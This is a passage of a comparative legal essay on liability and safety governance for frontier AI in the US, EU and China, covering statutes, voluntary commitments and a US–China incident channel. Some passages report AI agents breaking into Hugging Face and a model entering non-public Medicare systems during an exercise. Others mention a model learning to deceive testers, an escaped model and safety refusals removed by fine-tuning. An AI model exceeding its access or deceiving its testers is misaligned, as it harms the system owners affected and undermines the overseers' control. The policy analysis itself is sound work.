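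The second answer is weaker than the first. A regulator can require a test without knowing whether the chance of disaster is 0.2 or 0.02 per cent, but in Weil's example that difference cuts the award from 2 billion dollars to 200 million. The punitive damages in his example are also 200 times the ordinary damages. The US Supreme Court has indicated that few awards above single-digit ratios are constitutional. Present law also normally requires malice or recklessness for punitive damages.

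Many scholars favour strict liability for AI harms because fault is hard to prove inside an opaque system. In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld (2026) argues that it could leave potential victims worse off, because the cost of insuring them against injury could rise by more than they gain in safety. His objection is strongest for common accidents, where victims often have other insurance. It is much weaker for the catastrophes that worry Weil, because insurers would not cover them fully under any rule.

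Weil accepts that his scheme fails if no serious accident or near miss comes before the catastrophe. It would also need more legislation in China than in the United States, because Chinese courts can award punitive damages only where a statute provides for them. The Civil Code allows them when a maker knew its product was defective and the defect caused death or serious injury, but the courts would first have to accept that a model is a product.

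### American statutes for frontier developers

California first tried to make reasonable care a duty that applied before anyone was hurt. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations and cost over 100 million dollars. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent such a model from causing or materially enabling "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack that did 500 million dollars in damage. They would also have needed a written safety protocol, yearly outside audits and the ability to shut down models under their control.

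To judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of its protocol, whether it had followed the protocol and how it compared with other developers. Under the bill, the attorney general could have sued but victims could not. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

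SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, took effect in January 2026 and replaced the general duty with disclosure. Its strictest provisions apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and comply with it. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

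The statute does not forbid a dangerous release. Each developer writes its own framework, so a developer that promises little has few commitments it could breach. However, the statute's rule on internal use covers models that have not been released to customers, which China's 2023 Measures do not.

New York's RAISE Act followed a similar path. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited releases that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature bring it closer to SB 53, and the amended law dropped the prohibition. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to report incidents within 72 hours, and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. The governors of California and New York thus both preferred published commitments to a general duty of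 care that officials could enforce.

The federal government may override both states' laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, though an order can't repeal them. A discussion draft from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and, in exchange, subject the largest developers to audits twice a year, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), although one of its two sponsors is a Democrat.

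The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law in late October, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal attempt to override the states since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A June 2026 executive order asks agencies to design a voluntary scheme that would give the government up to 30 days with a frontier model before release. The order rejects mandatory licensing, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026).

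### The European Union

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a binding safety duty for frontier developers. It presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. The developer must also test the model, including with adversarial attacks, reduce any systemic risks it finds, secure the model and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, examine models and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

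"Reduce the risks" is nearly as vague as "take reasonable care", so the Commission had independent experts write a Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Companies sign it voluntarily and can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories must write a safety framework and give the Commission a report on each model by the time they release it. They must also bring in outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already known to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, but it must still meet the Act's duties in some other way.

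Victims cannot claim compensation under the AI Act, but they can rely on national fault law and a new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The directive defines software, including AI systems, as a product, which settles by statute a question that divides the courts in Hangzhou and San Francisco. Claimants do not have to prove fault, but they must prove a defect, the damage and the link between them. A court can order the company to disclose evidence and will presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect where the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that a defect is likely.

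Only individuals can claim under the Directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property or loss of data. Ms Tan's freight company could not claim for the blackmailer's attack, because it is a company and because cancelled orders are economic losses. The Directive also excludes free open-source software that nobody supplies as part of a business.

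A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have helped claimants such as Ms Tan by letting courts presume that a company's proven fault caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission dropped it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement among lawmakers. Most claims outside product liability therefore still depend on proving fault under the law of one of 27 countries, so a European company is in much the same position as a Chinese one.

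### Point by point

The three systems compare roughly as follows.

| | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the duty protects | People at foreseeable risk; under state statutes, the public | The public; injured individuals under product liability | The public, as regulators see it; injured people under the Civil Code |
| Who sets the standard | Judge and jury; under SB 53, largely the developer | Legislators, the Code of Practice and judges | Ministries, TC260 and judges |
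| When the safety duty begins | Whenever conduct creates a risk; SB 53 also covers internal use | Around the training of a very large model | Mostly when a company prepares a public service |
| Who proves what | The claimant or the attorney general proves the breach | The Commission proves a breach; claimants get some presumptions | The regulator proves the violation and the company can disprove fault; in court the claimant usually proves fault |
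| Who enforces it | Victims and attorneys general | The Commission; victims in national courts | Regulators; victims in the people's courts |
| Outside checks | Voluntary, though large developers must disclose them | Outside evaluators under the Code, with exceptions | The regulator reviews services that can influence public opinion before they open |

SB 53 and the AI Act are more like primary-entity responsibility than negligence. Under all three, a company must set up systems in advance and answer to a public authority, and someone hurt by a breach cannot sue for that breach alone. The Chinese counterpart to Garcia's suit is a claim under Article 1165 of the Civil Code, the ordinary fault rule. Comparing American negligence with China's administrative duties therefore makes the two countries' law look more different than it is.

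The Chinese system includes private lawsuits and industry participation as well as state command. In the hallucination case, a private user sued and a court weighed the company's precautions, while companies help write the TC260 standards that regulators later apply. Western oversight also goes beyond litigation. Europe relies on a regulator with powers to inspect, and the American cases have so far produced settlements instead of rulings on what care a chatbot company owes.

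The duties differ most in what triggers them. American and European rules for frontier models apply according to the computing power used to train the model, while China's binding rules apply according to the service offered and its effect on the public. A small chatbot that discusses the news can therefore need more official clearance in China than a far more powerful model that its maker uses only internally. California's frontier rules would cover the internal model but not the chatbot.

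The duties also cover different risks. A Chinese security assessment mainly checks for unlawful content and discrimination, whereas European testing focuses on dangers such as an attack on a hospital's network. China's AI Safety Governance Framework lists similar dangers but is voluntary. GCSP does not mention this distinction when it counts China's frameworks as evidence of convergence.

GCSP also proposes a common deadline of about 72 hours for reporting serious incidents. New York has chosen 72 hours, but California allows 15 days in most cases, and Europe's Code of Practice sets between 2 and 15 days depending on the harm. China's 2025 cybersecurity rules set the shortest deadline, giving most network operators four hours to report a relatively serious incident. The rules would probably cover stolen model weights, but not a laboratory's discovery that its model had learned to deceive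 testers.

American developers routinely fight regulators and claimants in court, where a judge can strike down a rule. Chinese companies seldom sue their regulators, so a regulatory summons can bring changes quickly.

### An open-weight model and an attack abroad

Suppose a company publishes the weights of a model that can break into computer networks on its own. The company had found in testing that the model could do this and that a day of extra training removes its refusals. Two months later, a group that has never dealt with the company removes the refusals this way, points the model at hospital networks in Chile and leaves it running. Forty patients die and the damage comes to 1.2 billion dollars. The police never identify the group.

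If the company is in California, the families and hospitals can sue it there, as the Canadian families in the Tumbler Ridge cases have done. The company will probably ask the judge to send the case to Chile. It will also argue that criminals caused the harm, but that defence is weak when the crime is the danger its tests revealed. Weil thinks a developer could plausibly be liable if terrorists built a weapon with a modified open model.

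The jury would then consider precautions. If the company put the chance of such an attack at 1 per cent, the expected loss was 12 million dollars, not counting the deaths. Giving hospitals' software suppliers three months to repair their systems before publication might have cost less, though the claimants would have to show that the delay would have prevented this attack. The company could reply that B, the burden of precaution, also includes honest users' losses during the delay, and would probably add that publishing weights is speech.

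If SB 53 applies, the company must report the attack, but it owes a penalty only if it broke the statute, for example by ignoring its own framework. It matters whether the model was left running without meaningful human oversight, because the statute's definition of catastrophic risk covers a cyberattack only if a model carries it out that way. An attack that people directed at every step might fall outside the definition.

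If the company is in France and its model is above the threshold, the AI Act applies even though the weights are free, because the exemption for open models does not cover models with systemic risk. The company had to test the model and reduce the risks before publishing it. Releasing it with refusals that anyone could remove in a day looks like a breach. The Commission could fine the company and order a recall, though a recall would achieve little once other people had copies.

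The Chilean families might not benefit from the new Product Liability Directive, because under EU rules on cross-border claims a French court would normally apply the law of Chile, where the harm occurred. If the hospitals had been in Spain, the families, but not the hospitals, could have used the Directive, provided the court decided that the company had published the model as part of its business.

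If the company is in Hangzhou, the 2023 Measures probably do not apply, and no other Chinese rule clearly required it to run the tests or act on them. Summoning the company or questioning it about export licences would not compensate anyone.

The victims could sue in China, where the court would first have to decide which country's law governs. Under Chinese law they would have to prove fault, as Ms Tan would. The company might also benefit from the Supreme People's Court's leniency towards free open-source modules whose developers explain the risks, though it is unclear whether an entire frontier model counts as a module. If it does, the company could protect itself by disclosing that its safeguards can be removed in a day, but that information would also be useful to attackers.

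In all three places, as in Ms Tan's case, the company's own tests would be the victims' best evidence. A company that had tested nothing would be in breach in Europe and probably in California, where a large developer has to publish and follow a method for assessing these risks. In China, a court would have to decide whether it was in breach. The company would face the firmest duty before release in Europe and the greatest risk from a jury in California.

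Few developers could pay 1.2 billion dollars. The victims might do better to sue in Chile and then ask a court in the developer's country to enforce the judgment. Chinese courts enforce foreign judgments only under a treaty or on the basis of reciprocity. Weil suggests a treaty under which countries, particularly the United States and China, would enforce each other's tort judgments, though he admits it may not be feasible.

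## What China and other countries have agreed on advanced AI, and whom it binds

The treaty that Weil suggests does not exist, and no other treaty obliges China and the United States to control their frontier developers. Since 2023, governments and companies have produced declarations, pledges and summit statements, and one agreement to found an organisation.

China's work-safety law settles who carries a duty, what they must do, who checks and what follows a breach. The international texts on AI answer far less:

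| Text | Who carries the duty | What they must do | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration (November 2023) | 28 states and the EU; developers in general terms | Study the risks together; developers should test their systems | Nobody |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments (May 2024) | The companies that signed | Publish a safety framework; hold back models whose risks they cannot contain | Anyone who reads what the companies publish |
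| Biden–Xi statement (November 2024) | The two governments | Keep decisions to use nuclear weapons under human control | Nobody |
| AI Industry Alliance commitments (December 2024) | The Chinese companies that signed | Run a safety team, test models, disclose practices | The alliance, informally |
| China's global governance action plan (July 2025) | Nobody in particular | Mostly general encouragement | Nobody |
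| US–China dialogue and incident channel (September 2026) | The two governments | Keep talking; warn each other of serious incidents | Nobody |

The table has no column for what follows a breach because none of these texts provides for a penalty.

### Bletchley and Seoul

China signed the Bletchley Declaration at the British government's summit in November 2023. The signatories agreed that developers of unusually powerful AI have a "particularly strong responsibility for ensuring the safety" of those systems, through testing and other measures. The Chinese concept of primary-entity responsibility (*zhuti zeren*) also places a duty on the company, but pairs it with government supervision. The declaration has no supervisor and no equivalent of the Chinese term. In Zhou Yongkun's terms, it gives developers *zeren* in the sense of a duty but not in the sense of a consequence.

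The Seoul commitments of May 2024 are much more specific, and companies made them, not states. Sixteen signed at first, including the Beijing company Zhipu, now also known as Z.ai. Nvidia, the American start-up Magic and two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined later. Each signatory promised to:

- assess a model's risks before release and, where appropriate, before and during training;
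- set thresholds above which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it;
- not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds;
- publish a framework explaining all this before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

Companies choose their own thresholds and may withhold information if publishing it would increase the risk or reveal too much commercial information. But the promise not to develop goes beyond anything in China's 2023 Measures, which cover a model only once a company offers it to the public. Zhipu also accepted more than the Chinese government, which took part in the Seoul summit but did not sign the ministers' statement.

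### The Industry Alliance's version

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Zhipu, signed safety commitments (人工智能安全承诺) that China's AI Industry Alliance had drawn up. The alliance is an industry body, but its secretariat is a research academy under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. A company that ignored the pledge would therefore disappoint people close to one of its regulators.

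The commitments overlap considerably with those made in Seoul. Signatories promised to set up safety teams, test models with simulated attacks before release, be more open about what their models can do and where they fail, and support research on frontier risks. They also promised to protect data and computing infrastructure, which the Seoul commitments cover more briefly. A July 2025 revision put more emphasis on frontier risks and international cooperation.

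The alliance's text omits the parts of the Seoul commitments that could cost a company money, namely the risk thresholds and the promise not to release a model that exceeds them. A signatory to the alliance's text would keep its promise by running tests, even if they showed that its model could attack hospital networks. Under the Seoul commitments, it would have to decide in advance whether such a result was intolerable and, if so, fix the model or withhold it.

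The alliance's pledge contains duties close to those in Article 7 of the 2022 algorithm rules, such as putting someone in charge, setting internal procedures and testing. But its legal form is different. Its central term is *chengnuo* (承诺), a promise that a company chooses to make, whereas primary-entity responsibility applies whether or not the company agrees to it.

### Do companies keep such promises?

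Some companies keep the commitments they signed at Seoul, usually the parts that are easy or visible. By late 2025 METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frontier safety policies. All twelve had signed at Seoul, but the count did not include the other eight signatories, among them all three Chinese companies. xAI published only a draft by the February deadline, then missed its own deadline for the final version by about three months.

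A company can publish a framework and still face disputes over whether it follows it. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the safety report that usually accompanies a major model. The first version of the report came weeks later and gave little detail. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promise. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments, and nobody had the authority to settle the dispute.

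Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI changed its own so that it may relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. This is understandable in a race, but it lets the least careful company lower the standard for the others.

The most systematic evidence concerns an older set of American commitments, the eight that companies voluntarily made to the White House in 2023. Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani (2025) scored sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53 per cent, and the highest, OpenAI's, was 83 per cent. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17 per cent, and eleven companies scored zero. Because the scores cover only public disclosures, a company could protect its weights well and still score poorly. People outside the company could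 not distinguish it from one that had taken no precautions.

Low scores for Chinese companies are harder to interpret. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, gave Zhipu and DeepSeek failing grades in its *AI Safety Index*. It added that Chinese firms have less reason to regulate themselves because the state already regulates them, and that its criteria, such as published whistleblowing policies, are less customary in China. The first point holds for content, which regulators supervise closely, but not for frontier risks, because the official AI Safety Governance Framework that covers them is voluntary. A Chinese company that ignores its pledge on those risks therefore generally has no legal duty to address them either.

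In California, by contrast, a large developer that breaks its own published framework now faces a penalty under SB 53.

### The nuclear statement

On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their own published summaries of the meeting, which makes it unusually well documented for a summit statement. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022.

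The statement does not cover companies, so primary-entity responsibility does not apply to it. It would also be nearly impossible to verify, since no government will let a rival inspect the software in its nuclear command system. It probably survives because neither side wants to break it. No general would gain much by letting a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons, whereas a company can gain a great deal by releasing a model early.

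### The action plan, the new organisation and the safety association

China's proposals give states the leading role. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan, published at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, has thirteen points. The one on safety calls for risk assessment, emergency arrangements, shared information about threats, and management of AI according to its level of risk. It does not assign these tasks to anyone.

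The Global AI Governance Initiative, an earlier Chinese text that Xi announced in October 2023, came closer. It called on "research and development entities" (研发主体) to make AI more explainable and predictable and to keep it under human control. The word for "entities" is the same *zhuti* as in *zhuti zeren*, and here it means "organisation". The sentence names the developer as the one who must act, which the 2023 Measures mostly do not, but it provides for no supervision.

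China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization on the day it published the action plan, and governments signed the founding agreement in Shanghai a year later. Asia Times (2026) reports that 28 nations, mainly from the Global South, formed AI partnerships with China at the July 2026 conference. Many of them are probably among the organisation's first members, though a partnership is not the same as membership.

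Of the texts discussed here, only the founding agreement can bind states as a treaty does. Such agreements usually cover membership, voting, funding and the location of the headquarters. Requiring members to regulate their developers would normally take a further agreement, and one without the United States would leave out most of the world's strongest models.

The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched around the Paris summit of February 2025, is China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and the United States. Its Chinese name, which calls it a research network, is more accurate than the English one, because it links existing bodies such as Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. It can send experts to joint testing exercises and represent Chinese researchers abroad, but it cannot make a company hand over a model.

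### How the 2026 dialogue began

American and Chinese officials held only one formal meeting on AI before 2026, in Geneva in May 2024, and announced no concrete result. Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. According to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, they agreed to launch a dialogue between governments. But Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the leaders discussed the idea without formalising it. Specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were uncertain about the promise of the new channels.

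On 8 September, three American agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by training on their output. The agencies said the Chinese government probably knew. China called the accusation groundless.

Twelve days later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. China's commerce ministry described the result as the first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism" (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). This meant trade officials were leading the talks on AI safety. They have a working relationship and direct access to their leaders, but neither the Treasury nor the commerce ministry supervises how companies test models.

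Bessent proposed that the US and China notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. The negotiators left out chip export controls, and China did not immediately accept the proposal, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Leaving chips out was probably sensible, because that dispute could easily have taken over the meeting. But China most wants concessions on chips, so leaving them out also gave it less reason to offer much in return.

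### Two accounts of one agreement

Xi visited Washington later that week. He called for AI to stay under human control and Trump resisted new curbs, as The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported from the White House. The two governments nevertheless agreed on a regular dialogue and an incident channel. They did not publish a joint text. Each issued its own statement, and ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both:

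| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Next round | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Purpose of the channel | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the two versions may mean the same thing. But *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also announced that the two sides had agreed to use the new term. China's statement does not use it. If the governments cannot agree on a name, they may later disagree about what the dialogue covers. An American official could say the channel is for the most capable models, while a Chinese official could use it to complain about deepfakes of Chinese leaders made with an American app.

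"By November" gave the Americans slightly more freedom than "in November" to hold the next round early, but neither phrase creates an enforceable obligation.

A week after the summit, Brown (2026), in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*, still described the system as something the United States would propose. Most likely, the leaders had agreed that a channel should exist, but their officials still had to design it.

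### What would count as an incident

By mid-November the governments had not announced who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Two real incidents show why these details matter.

In July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents, working together without human direction, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers around the world, including many Chinese developers, share models. If the test for alerting another country is a threat to national security, American officials could reasonably have treated this as a crime against one company and told China nothing. But they should have alerted China at once if the test is a loss of control over a model, because Chinese developers needed to know whether the agents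 had tampered with the files those developers were downloading.

In the other incident, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian system for Medicare statistics during an internal exercise in June. OpenAI found no sign that the model had reached individual patients' records. This was arguably the more worrying of the two incidents as a warning about the technology, because the company was only training and evaluating the model. But Australia is not part of the arrangement, so a bilateral channel would not have alerted it, and China would have had no obvious right to be told either.

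A low threshold for alerts also has a drawback, because an alert reveals to a rival that a company's model failed, and perhaps how. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, cited by EconoTimes, expects cooperation to start with limited, non-sensitive technical information. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, worries instead that one government could mistake a technical accident for an attack because the two governments have no shared criteria for alerts or common idea of how to respond.

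Sun Chenghao, of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, thinks the channel can work without much trust, because each side only has to admit that it is vulnerable. He would start with named contacts, a classification of incidents and emergency procedures, which could clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis. Chinese cybersecurity rules already require something similar of companies, which have to grade an incident to determine how fast they must report it.

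Earlier hotlines between the United States and China have a discouraging record. When American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. In February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the Pentagon. Both times the governments had means of contact, but the Chinese side did not use them. An agreed duty to answer might help a little, but the American and Chinese statements contain none.

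The arrangement also has no role for companies, as Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore points out in Lim and Kok's article. This is a serious gap because the developer will usually know about an incident before its government does. The White House can warn Beijing about an escaped model only if the laboratory tells the White House. A Chinese alert would likewise depend on what Chinese companies must report to their government.

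### Testing before release

ChinaTechNews's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that he expected the dialogue to cover "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models" before their release. China's public summary does not list this subject and refers only broadly to risks and benefits.

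Exchanging best practices does not oblige anyone to test anything. It could still be useful, but China's official assessments centre on unlawful content and the voluntary American scheme on national security, so the two governments might exchange a lot of information and find that they had been testing for different things. A shared list of dangerous abilities, such as attacking hospital networks or helping to make a pathogen, would be more valuable than a shared commitment to testing.

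Trump's position limits how far this cooperation can go. When he agreed to the alert system in September, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

### Shenzhen and the missing round

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour, three days after Washington had tightened restrictions on advanced chips. Xi said that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The English version of the official summary does not mention the incident channel, testing or companies, so it identifies no one to whom primary-entity responsibility could apply. In Shenzhen, Xi gave the two governments the task of keeping AI under human control, which his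 2023 initiative had given to developers.

The same day, Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He also told NBC that he and Xi had agreed on at least some minimum safeguards but had not discussed what these would be, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Almost any conduct is therefore compatible with the agreement.

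Bessent went further the next day, announcing on CNBC that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. He gave two versions of the agreement in that interview, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In one, humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and in the other, AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". A drone that picks its own target in a small raid would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. China's summary of the meeting contains neither version, whereas both governments published the nuclear commitment in 2024. Until China confirms it, Bessent's announcement is better treated as the American account of a conversation than as an agreement.

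It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. The governments had not announced a date two days before the Shenzhen meeting, and neither Xinhua's summary of that meeting nor Bessent's reported remarks afterwards mention a separate session on AI. Officials may have met quietly or counted the leaders' conversation as the round, but they published no threshold for alerts or list of contacts.

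Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Their trade truce expires on 10 January (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*), so the officials who run the AI dialogue will also have tariffs to settle.

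## Whether primary-entity responsibility could support an international safety agreement

A treaty between China and the United States could not directly bind a laboratory in Hangzhou, because treaties bind only the states that join them. Each state would have to make a promise about its companies and use its own law to make them comply. International judges have explained what such a promise involves, most clearly in a case about seabed mining.

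### How a treaty reaches a company

Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a company may explore the deep seabed for minerals only if a state sponsors it. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) set out the sponsor's obligations in *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011). The sponsor must "ensure" that the company follows the treaty's rules. It applies those rules to the company through domestic law, so it must legislate, supervise and enforce, but it does not have to guarantee that the company complies. The tribunal called this an obligation of conduct rather than result, and identified it with due diligence, a state's duty to take reasonable measures to stop private actors under its control from harming others.

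Suppose two governments each sponsor a mining company, and both companies spill toxic sediment. The first government had passed suitable rules, inspected its company's ship and fined the company for an earlier lapse. It kept its promise and owes nothing, though the company may owe a great deal. The second government may have to pay compensation because it broke its promise by passing no rules.

In the Chinese text of the treaty, states 有责任确保 ("have the *zeren* to ensure") that companies comply. ITLOS distinguished this duty from the liability that follows when a state fails to fulfil it. Zhou Yongkun drew the same distinction between the two senses of *zeren*.

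Due diligence becomes stricter as knowledge improves and risks grow. A state must also act on plausible signs of danger when the science is incomplete. If the same standard applied to AI, a government could not excuse inaction on the grounds that nobody had yet proved a model could cause a disaster.

Some lawyers think states already owe such a duty. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues from the right to life that a state must address threats abroad that arise from AI development on its territory. The International Court of Justice gave this argument some support in its July 2025 opinion on climate change. The court wrote that a state may be responsible if it fails to limit private companies' emissions by law (reproduced in ELAW's *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change*, 2025). But the opinion was advisory, and it concerned emissions, which governments have had decades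 to agree on how to measure. They have not agreed on what reasonable care over a frontier model requires. Neither China nor the United States accepts the court's general jurisdiction, so one could not easily sue the other there. A treaty would be useful mainly because it could list the measures that count as reasonable.

### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear safety law already makes companies responsible for safety and binds states by treaty to supervise them. Article 9 of the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994) requires each state to ensure that "prime responsibility for the safety of a nuclear installation" rests with the licence holder, and that the licence holder meets this responsibility. Articles 7 and 8 require the state to run a licensing and inspection system, with a regulator separate from any body that promotes nuclear power. China and the United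 States are both parties.

China's domestic version is the National People's Congress's *Nuclear Safety Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017). Article 5 gives the operator "overall responsibility" (全面责任) for safety, and Article 6 gives the regulator responsibility for supervision. The law does not use the phrase *zhuti zeren*, but it has the same structure as the Work Safety Law, in which one organisation manages the risk and another checks it.

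The Nuclear Safety Law is much more precise than the AI rules about how operator and regulator work together. An operator needs a licence to site, build, run or decommission a plant. The regulator must send inspectors, who can enter the plant, read records, question staff and order corrections on the spot. It must also use technical experts with no stake in the applicant when it reviews a licence application. After an accident, the operator compensates the victims unless it proves that war, armed conflict, riot or a similar event caused the damage. Suppliers owe the victims nothing, though the operator can recover money from them if their contracts allow it. In Jun's case, where a laboratory, a start-up and a tutoring app all contributed to an injury, a similar rule would spare the flatmate from working out whose mistake mattered most.

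The Convention adds a check by other states. At least every three years, each government submits a report on how it has carried out its duties, and the other governments question and discuss it. The debates are confidential, but the parties publish a summary they have all agreed on. The Convention, which its preamble calls an "incentive" convention, provides for no penalties and no court, so states that disagree about it can only consult each other.

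Peer review can still influence a regulator that does not want to explain the same weakness to foreign experts twice, but it tests what the government reports, and the government may omit things. Visiting experts can investigate further. According to the government's 2019 white paper on nuclear safety, China hosted the agency's reviews of its nuclear regulation in 2000, 2004, 2010 and 2016. The white paper emphasizes the reviewers' praise, but the visits show that Beijing will let outsiders examine a sensitive industry if the terms suit it.

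*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) treats nuclear governance as a blueprint for AI. Other researchers are more doubtful. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviewed 43 studies and found that they repeatedly stress the same differences between AI and nuclear technology, which make verification much harder for AI. AI is software, it changes quickly, private companies lead its development, and governments have not agreed on its dangers as they did on those of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima.

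*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) replies that training a frontier model still takes very expensive equipment and a lot of energy. It also expects independent tests to provide firm evidence of the risks. The first reply is persuasive for training but doesn't address finished models. A reactor stays where it was built, and its licence holder can shut it down. But once a company has published a model's weights, thousands of people may hold copies, and the developer can no longer perform the duties of an operator.

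Much of this debate concerns an "IAEA for AI" modelled on the agency's safeguards, which check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The nuclear safety convention instead relies on each state's own regulator, so an AI version would not need foreign inspectors to count chips. That makes the convention a weaker model than the safeguards, but a more realistic one for Beijing and Washington.

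### The case for a good fit

A Chinese official who wanted to show that the country could implement a similar agreement on frontier AI might argue as follows:

1. Chinese law already names an organisation that must manage the risks of a service.
2. That organisation has to act before harm occurs, so nobody needs to wait for a victim.
3. The state can make companies comply quickly.
4. The list of duties can grow. Regulators have already extended it from factories to food, online posts, recommendation algorithms and synthetic video.
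5. So China could add safety tests for frontier models to the list without inventing a new legal concept.

The second and third premises are sound. Regulators showed the third when they got platforms to redesign group livestreams in the middle of a campaign. The first and fourth are weaker than they seem.

Chinese law mostly places responsibility for AI on those who provide services to the public. It barely reaches a laboratory that uses a powerful model only internally, or one that publishes the model's weights without running a service. China would therefore need a new rule to apply a treaty duty to developers. Its nuclear statute offers a precedent, since a plant needs its first approval long before it produces electricity. But the legislature has not begun drafting an AI statute, so the precedent shows only what China could do, and another government would want to see the rule before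 relying on it.

The fourth premise depends on what regulators know how to check. Internet regulators developed the duty to control content, and their security assessments still mostly test for unlawful or discriminatory output. Primary-entity responsibility is older than the internet rules and probably owes most to work safety, so its use in content control does not disqualify it. The shortage of expertise is more serious. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an analysis of the agencies behind the US–China dialogue, concludes that Beijing has no clearly empowered body to evaluate frontier risks. The Cyberspace Administration could already order a test for cyberattack skills, but it might struggle to judge the test's quality.

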